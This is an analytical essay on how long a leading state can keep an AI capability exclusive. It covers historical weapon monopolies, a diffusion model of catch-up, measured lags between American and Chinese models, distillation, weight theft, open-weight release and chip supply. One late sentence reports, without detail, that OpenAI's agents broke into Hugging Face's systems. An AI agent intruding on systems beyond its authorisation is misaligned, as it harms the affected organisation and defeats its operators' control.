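| Big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
| Practical public-key encryption | Britain, 1973 | American researchers, 1977 | 4 years |
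| Advanced stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 at the earliest | 12 years or more |

Five cases are too few to establish a law, but they rule out some simple explanations. China knew stealth fighters were feasible and was determined to have them, just as the Soviet Union was with the bomb, so a rival's determination and knowledge that a weapon is feasible do not guarantee a short monopoly. The Soviets had the basic industries for a bomb, or could take them from the countries they occupied, and they could mostly make up for what they lacked with labour, whereas China could not get reliable engines that way.

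Monopolies also tend to last longer when a technology's value depends on its being better than the rival's. The first Soviet bomb only had to explode, so a copy of a four-year-old design was good enough. But a stealth fighter has to evade radars that keep improving, so even a perfect copy of an old one may be of little use.

### How far the nuclear analogy applies to AI

Spies gave the Soviet Union drawings from the Manhattan Project, but it still had to build its own plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium. About 80 per cent of the project's cost went on the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, mostly for such plants, while scientific work accounted for only 8 per cent.

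Stealing an AI model is more like stealing a bomb's plutonium than its design. The weights are the result of the training run, so the thief doesn't have to pay for the computing power that produced them. The copy is also exact, so the thief avoids the problem of reliable manufacture that delayed China's fighters. A similar problem arises only when the thief tries to train a better model. Ord estimates that key atomic ideas leaked two months to two years after each breakthrough, and expects that AI laboratories with the same level of security would do no better. He concedes that only the Soviets spied so successfully, helped by recruits who believed in communism.

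But a copied model's usefulness depends on how much hardware the follower has to run it. Suppose the leader can run a million copies at once and the follower a thousand. A research task that takes ten million hours of model time would take the leader ten hours and the follower almost 14 months. The follower would be in a position like that of the Soviet Union in 1950, which had atomic bombs but only a few. How long it stayed there would depend on its supply of chips. The leader's extra hardware would hardly matter for tasks that need only a few copies, such as finding one flaw in an enemy's software.

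The nuclear analogy may mislead most by suggesting that a monopoly has a clear end date. An American aircraft picked up traces of the Soviet test within five days, and the president announced it within a month. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, doubts that any such signal would mark the arrival of superintelligence, since neither side is likely to have good enough intelligence to tell when the other has reached it. A government could therefore go on acting as if it still had a monopoly for much longer than the CIA did in 1949.

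## Catching up by own research and by the leader's knowledge

In the patent-race models, a follower learns from the leader at most that success is possible. The Soviet bomb project learned much more than that. In the economist Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower progresses through both its own research and diffusion from the leader. Each side moves along a single scale of capability at a predictable speed, with no element of luck, so at any time the follower is a definite distance behind.

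### The follower's speed

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's speed, in units of capability a month, is

a + dG

where a is the progress it makes by its own research, G is the gap between the leader's capability and its own, and d is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose a is 1, d is 0.1 and the follower is 39 units behind. It gains 1 unit a month from its own research and 3.9 from the leader's knowledge, 4.9 in all. If it were only 10 units behind, diffusion would add just 1 unit a month, because there would be less left to learn.

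Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, used the idea that a follower closes a fixed share of the gap to describe how fast businesses adopt existing techniques. They assumed that the share is larger where managers are better educated, and cited evidence that more educated American farmers had adopted productive innovations earlier. The businesses in their model do no research of their own, which is what a adds.

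### If the leader stops

Suppose the leader halts. The gap then shrinks by a + dG each month, quickly at first and more slowly as diffusion fades. To find out when it reaches zero, add a/d to the gap. The sum, G + a/d, shrinks at the constant rate d, so after t months it is e^(−dt) times what it was at the start. The follower has caught up when only a/d is left, and that takes

(1/d) ln(1 + dG/a) months,

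with G the gap at the moment the leader stopped. In the example, a/d is 10, so the sum has to fall from 49 to 10, which takes 10 × ln 4.9, or about 16 months. Without diffusion the follower would need 39. It closes the first half of the gap in five months and needs almost eleven for the second half, when it depends more and more on its own research.

The calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, can be shorter than the time needed to catch up. If both sides were moving at 4.9 units a month before the halt, the follower was 39/4.9, or eight months, behind, but it needs 16 months to catch up. The ratio of catch-up time to lag is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the halt (3.9 in the example). A follower that learned nothing from the leader would close an eight-month lag in eight months.

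### If the leader keeps moving

A leader that moves at a steady speed v adds v units to the gap each month, while the follower takes away a + dG. The gap stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

G = (v − a)/d.

If the leader in the example slows from 4.9 units a month to 2, the gap shrinks from 39 units towards 10. At a gap of 10 units, the follower gains 1 unit a month from its own research and 1 from diffusion, which matches the leader's 2.

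The follower can overtake if, and only if, its own research rate, a, exceeds the leader's rate of progress, v, because it has nothing left to learn from the leader once the two are level. A leader with v at least equal to a therefore keeps its lead, even if the follower is moving several times faster at first. If the leader slowed to 0.5 units a month, the follower would draw level after about 22 months. In Gan's model, no knowledge diffuses to the former leader after it falls behind, so the loss of the lead looks more lasting than it probably would be.

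His formulas also imply a limit that he does not state. At a steady speed, the lag in months is the gap divided by the leader's speed. Once the gap has settled, that comes to

(1 − a/v)/d.

Since 1 − a/v is always less than 1, the settled lag is always below 1/d months, however fast the leader moves. When d is 0.1, the limit is ten months.

| Leader's speed (units a month) | Settled gap (units) | Settled lag | Catch-up time if the leader then stops |
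|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 4.9 | 39 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 90 | 9 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 990 | 9.9 months | 46 months |

While both sides keep advancing, each new capability stays exclusive to the leader for the length of the settled lag. Raising the leader's speed from 10 units a month to 100 lengthens the lag by less than a month, because a faster leader opens a wider gap and the follower learns more from it. Halving d would double the lag. As in the patent race, slowing the rival works better for the leader than speeding up.

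The last column has no such limit, with the odd result that a leader keeps its latest capability to itself for longer by stopping than by carrying on. If a leader that has been moving at 4.9 units a month stops, the follower takes 16 months to reach that capability. If the leader carries on, the follower reaches it in eight months, because it can also learn from everything the leader has done since. This assumes that knowledge from far ahead helps with the next step, which is plausible when a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, but less so for engineering methods that only make sense on a larger system.

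The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It expects that if the United States slowed its own companies, China would slow down too, because Chinese firms would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

At the other extreme, d can be so large that nobody stays ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its findings at once, so all of them work from one shared frontier. He notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late and laboratories keep some research private.

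### The same lag can hide a growing gap

So far the leader has moved at a constant speed. If it accelerates, the lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows.

Nelson and Phelps assume the frontier grows exponentially at rate g. The follower eventually grows at the same rate, a fixed proportion behind. Their solution implies a lag of (1/g) ln(1 + g/d), which is always below 1/d. Suppose the frontier doubles every year and d is again 0.1 a month. When the leader is at 100, the follower is at 63. A year later they are at 200 and 127. The lag stays at 7.9 months, but the gap grows from 37 units to 73. If the frontier doubled every three months instead, the lag would be only 5.2 months, but the follower would have only 30 per cent of the leader's capability.

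The limit of 1/d months therefore still holds when the leader accelerates. A follower that relies only on diffusion is at a weighted average of the leader's past positions, and the average age of those positions is 1/d months. When the leader is speeding up, its recent gains raise that average above its position 1/d months ago. The limit fails when the leader slows down, so a leader that halts can be alone for longer than 1/d months.

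A follower can stay a fixed time behind the leader without learning from it. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA, a lead big enough to dominate all rivals), compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. If one car enters three seconds after the other, it stays three seconds behind, but the distance between them grows.

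The essay corrects the same writer's earlier assumption that a project could easily keep a lead of a few years while progress sped up. That is much harder if most progress comes from public research. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and both sides gain ten new ideas a month from public research, the leader is three months ahead. If public research then speeds up to a hundred ideas a month, the same 30 secret ideas put the leader only nine days ahead. The lead shrinks even though no knowledge has leaked from the leader, so this effect is separate from diffusion.

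The gap in months matters more for a technology that only has to work, such as the first atomic bombs, while the gap in units matters more for one that has to outperform the rival's, such as stealth fighters. AI that finds flaws in software could be either kind. It only has to work if the other side's AI has not yet repaired those flaws, but it has to outperform that AI if they have been repaired.

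### The numbers Gan uses for AI

For AI, Gan uses a version of the model in which research speeds up as AI models improve and computing power grows. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, covering the second half in the last three months.

On this scale, a six-month lag is a gap of 0.06 when the leader is at 0, 0.20 twelve months later, and 0.71 when the leader reaches 1. Solving the model's equations with Gan's values puts the follower slightly closer than that, at about 0.36 when the leader reaches 1, or roughly five months behind. The lag has shortened by about a month, but the gap in capability is eleven times what it was at the start.

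The values come from two judgments by the AI Futures Project. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan chooses a and d to fit a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. With these values, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. The limit on the lag, 1/d, is about nine months.

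The 81 per cent figure is what the equation implies if both judgments are right, and nobody has measured it. It is sensitive to those judgments. In the constant-speed version, with the catch-up time still at 12 months, diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it. Gan used an AI model to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all of it.

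Diffusion matters this much only if the follower's own research is very weak, running at 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace, so the follower could reach 13 per cent with just 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. This implication could be tested against data. If Chinese developers do much more original research than the model implies, either the diffusion share is too high or they would catch up in less than a year.

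Gan shows how much difference this would make by keeping the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed fixed while varying the share of its progress that comes from diffusion. The follower catches a halted leader in 7.6 months if diffusion supplies 41 per cent of its progress instead of 81, and in six months if diffusion supplies none. A follower that relies on the leader can therefore look as close today as one that does its own research, and only a halt by the leader or a cut in the flow of knowledge would distinguish them.

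The leader is also very hard to overtake because the follower's own research is weak. At full speed, the leader in Gan's model puts 50 per cent of its computing power into making models more capable. It could cut that share to 0.86 per cent and stay ahead indefinitely. If it cut the share to 0.5 per cent and put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety research, the follower would pass it after about 20 months.

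### Whether the share stays constant

Everything so far depends on d, which Gan treats as a constant. The first doubt is whether a stronger leader speeds up the follower at all. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares AI developers' new models with their previous ones and with the best rival models, one type of capability at a time. Developers improved most where they lagged. But after controlling for the quality of a developer's previous model, the study found no evidence that a stronger rival predicted a stronger new model. The estimated effect was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12.

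If developers closed a tenth of the gap each month and released a model every six months, that effect should be about 0.45, well above the study's range of error. This is evidence against a large diffusion term, but it is not decisive, because the study compares companies rather than countries. It also controls for each model's release quarter, so it would miss any diffusion that lifted all developers at the same time.

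Even if the diffusion is real, the leader may be able to reduce it by keeping more of its work secret. In Gan's calibrated model, halving d lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, his stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens it to 13.3. Both figures start from today's gap, which widens if the secrecy lasts and the leader keeps advancing. In the simple example, with the leader advancing 4.9 units a month, halving d would eventually double the lag from eight months to 16 and the catch-up time from 16 months to 32, though the first half of that increase would take 14 months. Secrecy can also leave the leader with less money for research, since a project that does not sell its innovations gives up that income.

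How much a follower benefits from the leader's knowledge may also depend on its hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that developers with large computing budgets gain far more from new algorithms than those with small ones. Efficiency improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers who kept expanding at the frontier, while algorithmic progress for smaller developers was closer to the rate of hardware improvement. The most valuable methods can also look unimpressive in small experiments, so a follower short of chips may not know which ones to copy.

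In Gan's equation, computing power affects only the follower's own research (a). If diffusion (d) also depends on chips, restricting chips reduces both terms. In the simple example, cutting a by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 16 months to 18, while cutting both a and d by a quarter raises it to 21.

Researchers have not settled how strong this dependence on scale is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimates that a new algorithm helps equally at every budget, and leaves the alternative to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding that progress has favoured large budgets, but suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were doing large runs. A developer with a long-term shortage of computing power would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs. In that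 case, a follower cut off from chips would gain less from the leader's discoveries but might make discoveries of its own that are more useful to it.

A follower can also be too far behind to use what it learns. In Gan's model this never happens, because a wider gap always means faster diffusion. Benhabib and Spiegel's *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2002) compares that assumption with one in which diffusion becomes less effective as the leader gets further away. Suppose the leader grows by 8 per cent a month, the follower's own research gives it 1 per cent, and c, the strength of diffusion, is 5 per cent a month. Under the first assumption, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each month and settles at 42 per cent of the leader's level. Under the second, diffusion can never add more than c, so the follower grows by at most 6 per cent a month and falls ever further behind.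 If c were 10 per cent, the follower's growth would eventually match the leader's, and it would settle at 30 per cent of the leader's level.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the version in which distance from the leader weakens diffusion fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They call this result reassuring but not a formal test, and their paper was a preliminary draft.

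Years of schooling are a poor measure of a state that already trains models close to the frontier. For AI, the equivalent threshold would probably depend on experienced researchers and chips, and China is more likely to be above it than a country starting its first programme. But a follower can fall below the threshold without getting any worse, if the leader starts growing faster than the follower can through its own research plus the most that diffusion can add. In Gan's scenario, the leader accelerates just when the gap is widening most.

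## How far behind rival AI programmes are and how they keep up

While both sides keep advancing, the leader alone has each new capability for as many months as the follower is behind. Three organisations have measured this gap for American and Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists its comparisons of open and closed models in *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and followed with its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills, the ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems.

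| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, all subjects | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, all subjects | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, all subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months in all subjects, 4 in cyber |
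| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI names the American models that GLM-5.2 matches but does not give the lag in months, so the figures here are the time between those models' release dates and GLM-5.2's.

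### How to read a lag in months

A model's lag can be measured from the date an American model first reached its score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 five months earlier. But Epoch's error range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, Kimi K2.6 would be eight months behind, and at the top it would be level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. The American scores are about as uncertain, so an average over many models is much more reliable than the lag of any one.

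The lag also grows whenever the follower has nothing new to release. In the scores Epoch published at the end of 2025, the best Chinese result stayed at about 145.3 from late July to December, while the best American result rose from 147.4 to 154.0. China's lag therefore grew by five months over that period, and a good release in January could have removed most of it.

Epoch's estimates of a four-month lag for open models and a seven-month lag for China cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. The strongest open models in the 2026 comparison were all Chinese. China's best model is at least as good as its best open one, so on this index China's average lag in early 2026 was at most about four months. That figure may be too low, because Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

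An eight-month lag can mean a large difference in what models can do. CAISI compares models using a method that psychologists developed for exams, which gives each model a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty. The chance of success depends on the difference between the two. A model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time.

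The lag also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills narrowed over the following year. But AISI warns that this does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that the American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

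### Why developers report smaller gaps

Developers usually report smaller gaps than independent testers. By DeepSeek's own data, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind because it used different tests, which it had chosen before seeing the results. Some of these tests are not public, so developers can't train for them. One such test, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it, against 60 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. On a public set of graduate science questions, the three models scored 90, 91 and 96.

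Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on that test, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro had, even though China's overall lag had shortened from eight months to six. The two models' scores are within the margin of error of each other, but they suggest that some of the improvement was on tests that developers can prepare for.

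Kimi K3 also looked stronger on its developer's own benchmarks than in an outside test of its cyber capabilities. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks that the developer, Moonshot, had published. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. A week after its release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. However, an independent index of general ability ranked Kimi K3 third in the world.

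CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so it could have a motive to find a large gap. But its figures are close to those of Epoch and AISI, and it published its method and most of its tests.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models' performance gap fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. Such figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by three percentage points on a school mathematics competition and by 34 on PortBench. As both sides approach full marks on the easier tests, the percentage gap shrinks towards zero, even if the lag in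 months stays the same.

Nearly all these comparisons cover released models, and a government may have access to better ones. For example, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If American developers withhold more than Chinese developers do, the real lag is longer than the measured one.

### Ideas that anyone can copy

Chinese developers lag American ones by about half a year, which is short given how much less computing power they have. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts total American computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

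The second figure is a rough check on Gan's model of diffusion. Under his assumption about how computing power affects research speed, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would work at a quarter of the leader's pace. That is about double the 13 per cent that follows from his numbers. If the ratio for research computing is similar to the national one, Chinese developers owe less of their progress to American knowledge than he calculates.

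Epoch considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to keep up. It can innovate faster than the leader, reproduce the leader's innovations, or train on the output of the leader's models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leader. If a new method makes both three times as efficient, the leader still has a tenfold advantage.

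Epoch does not expect poorer developers to innovate faster. Scarce compute gives them a reason to try risky ideas that use less of it, and DeepSeek has invented several influential methods. But testing ideas takes up most of AI developers' compute, and the richest developers can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering), have come from developers with plenty of compute.

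Published research helps the leader as well as the follower. American developers read DeepSeek's papers and can study its published models, so the exchange does not clearly favour China. Developers who read about a method still have to find out whether it works in a large training run.

Seeing that something works can be enough to prompt others to try it. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months with little public information. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had several imitators within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its own reasoning model, R1, with a tenth of the computation used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative. These cases show that imitation can be fast, but not how often, because failed attempts get much less attention. Epoch also points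 out that imitation takes time even when the follower knows exactly what to do. If the new training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to advance.

### Researchers who move

Researchers carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and how to keep a large training run stable. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the flow of talent favours the United States. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States.

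Pay partly explains this. Qian estimates that salaries at Chinese developers are roughly an eighth of those at American ones. In Epoch's narrower comparison, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn only about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A researcher who moves to China also has fewer chips for experiments.

These figures are good evidence against a general brain drain to China, but weaker evidence that little knowledge gets there, because the spread of knowledge can depend on a few people. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, returned from the United States, and his company went on to build Kimi K3. Qian's 100 researchers also exclude everyone who never left China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours says that more and more of them are staying there to work.

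### Distillation

Distillation gives the follower examples of what a stronger model does, but not the weights or methods that produced them. Epoch thinks this route helps poorer developers most, because the leader has already paid for the expensive part of development.

DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its own R1 model. R1 scored 97 per cent on a mathematics test and 72 per cent on a science test.

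| Model trained on R1's answers | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 94% | 62% |
| 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

The small models retained mathematical skill well, but their science scores fell by more than half. A follower can therefore copy a narrow skill with very little compute, but needs much more to copy broad ability. Epoch estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed across a range of subjects several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy, and its examples measure different things. One developer needed only a sixth of the usual training data, but distillation was just one part of its method.

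If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, and if it goes six times as far, to 1.7-fold. If, for illustration, the leader's effective compute (its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gap is a lag of 12 months and a 3.3-fold gap is a lag of a little over six. Threefold distillation would therefore roughly halve the lag, bringing it close to what Epoch and CAISI measure. But Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said that the gap with American AI might be widening.

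Distillation has limits beyond how much compute it saves. The follower still needs a capable model to train and a way for that model to learn by trial and error, because copying answers does not seem to be enough for strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Models that rely on distillation may also do better on well-known tests than on other tasks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. That would make sense if the stronger models refuse such requests from the public, because Moonshot could not then train Kimi K3 on their answers. But nobody has shown that this is the reason, and Moonshot may instead have done less training of its own on cyber tasks.

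### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the output of its Claude models. Epoch relays an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude. That is plausibly enough to matter, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) claims that Chinese developers opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round access restrictions and harvest American models' output. It attributes China's position near the frontier to talent, distillation and gaps in the export controls. It argues that the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by closing off both illicit compute and distillation.

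Anthropic is asking the government to make it harder for Chinese models to compete, and it has a commercial interest in this because they are much cheaper than its own. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing firm Vals AI had several models build the same online coffee shop. The work cost $49 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $12 with Kimi K3. Polsia, an American start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder said he would simply use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

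The accusation may still be true. Anthropic can see its customers' records, which outsiders can't, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned distillation by Chinese firms. But they are competitors too, and Anthropic's paper includes no reply from the firms it accuses. The paper cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's developers depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. This is fairly good evidence that distillation is common in China, but it doesn't show how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

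A lag of 12 to 24 months is harder to support. If a follower's own research keeps the same pace relative to the leader's speed, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month would have to halve for a six-month lag to grow to 12 months, and fall to a quarter for it to reach 24 months. Stopping distillation might halve that share, but cutting it to a quarter would probably also require the follower to have far fewer chips.

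A test of this may be under way. In November 2026, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and named a crackdown on distillation as one of the pressures on their developers. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much the crackdown contributed, because export controls are tightening at the same time.

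### Theft

A follower that steals a model's weights gets that model without the usual lag, along with capabilities that the developer blocks in the public version. Stolen methods are less useful at first, but they can help with every later model, and an employee can memorise them and take them elsewhere.

Public evidence that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights is weak. The report behind the June order against Anthropic concerned a China-linked group that may have gained access to Mythos, which does not mean it obtained the weights. The measured lag is indirect evidence against the theft of weights for commercial use. If a Chinese firm had released a copy of the best American model soon after it appeared, the lag would have fallen almost to zero, and no independent tester has found that. But a state that wanted a stolen model for espionage or weapons research would have good reason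 not to release it, so the public record could look the same whether or not a theft had occurred. Theft is therefore the most uncertain of these channels for a government trying to estimate how long it will be alone with a capability.

### Why a follower gives its models away

Most of China's leading developers publish the weights of their best models, which brings in little money directly. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

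But a firm that is behind has less to lose by publishing its model. Customers who want the best model will buy it from the leader, so the follower has to compete on price and on things the leader does not offer. An open model lets a company keep its data on its own machines, change the model to suit its needs and carry on using it if the developer withdraws it. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers. The follower also needs fewer chips because other people pay for the computing power to run its model. It can learn from the changes they make, too.

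Success encourages imitation. After DeepSeek published R1, several other Chinese developers released open models, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed ones.

Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities beyond the states that can develop them. Suppose the United States has a capability in January and a Chinese firm reaches it in July. If the firm keeps its model closed, two countries have the capability, and each can still refuse it to everyone else. If the firm publishes the weights, every state with enough hardware to run the model has the capability in July, including states that could never have trained such a model. American exclusive control lasts six months in both cases, but publication prevents a further period in which only the United States and China have the capability.

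A small state without a data centre may be able to use Kimi K3 by renting access from someone who has one. Moonshot's licence lets third parties run the model on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that even models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

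A model that is half a year old can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair flaws before an open model can find them. The developer of an open model can't monitor how people use it after release, and users can remove its safeguards.

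When a follower publishes its model's weights, the leader benefits too because it can use the model, though it usually has a better one. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

A follower that catches up has more reason to stop publishing its weights, because it would then be giving away a capability that few others have. Anthropic says that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models closed, and Epoch has seen Alibaba move in that direction. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 two months after Anthropic's paper, and China has several developers near its own frontier. CAISI noted their growing number in November 2025, when it tested an earlier Kimi model. If Alibaba closes its models and Moonshot does not,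 other states lose very little. The United States and China could keep a capability to themselves only if every developer that reached it kept its weights private, and Beijing would probably have to order Chinese developers to do so.

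## Chips, suppliers and the programmes that depend on them

Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, and anyone can copy them for the price of a few hard disks. Building the next model takes chips, which have to be manufactured, and frontier developers need far more of them each year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a data centre just large enough for this year's biggest run would have 24 per cent of the capacity needed for next year's, and 6 per cent of that needed the year after. A state that loses its monopoly on a model can therefore still decide who gets the chips for the model's successor. Control over chips does less to keep an existing capability exclusive, because developers keep finding ways to get the same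 results with less computing power.

### Who makes an AI chip

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but do not make them. A factory prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use longer wavelengths, so a factory must expose the finest patterns several times, which is slower and riskier. The finished silicon then goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the chip working.

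The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The table's entries on China's position at each step follow Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

| Step | Leading companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States) | Huawei's best chip has about half the power of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022 |
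| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Its own advanced machines are unlikely before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Chinese HBM is two generations behind |

No single state controls all four steps of AI chip production. The United States can forbid Nvidia to sell chips to China, but it needs Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation to keep EUV machines, factory capacity and memory from China. It has some leverage over these countries because their companies use American technology.

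China needs every step of chipmaking to produce its own chips, so losing one can be enough to hold it back. But a finished chip has already been through every step, so one seller of finished or nearly finished chips can undo the effect of everyone else's restraint. McGuire says that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled both, and Epoch expects it to use up the rest in 2026.

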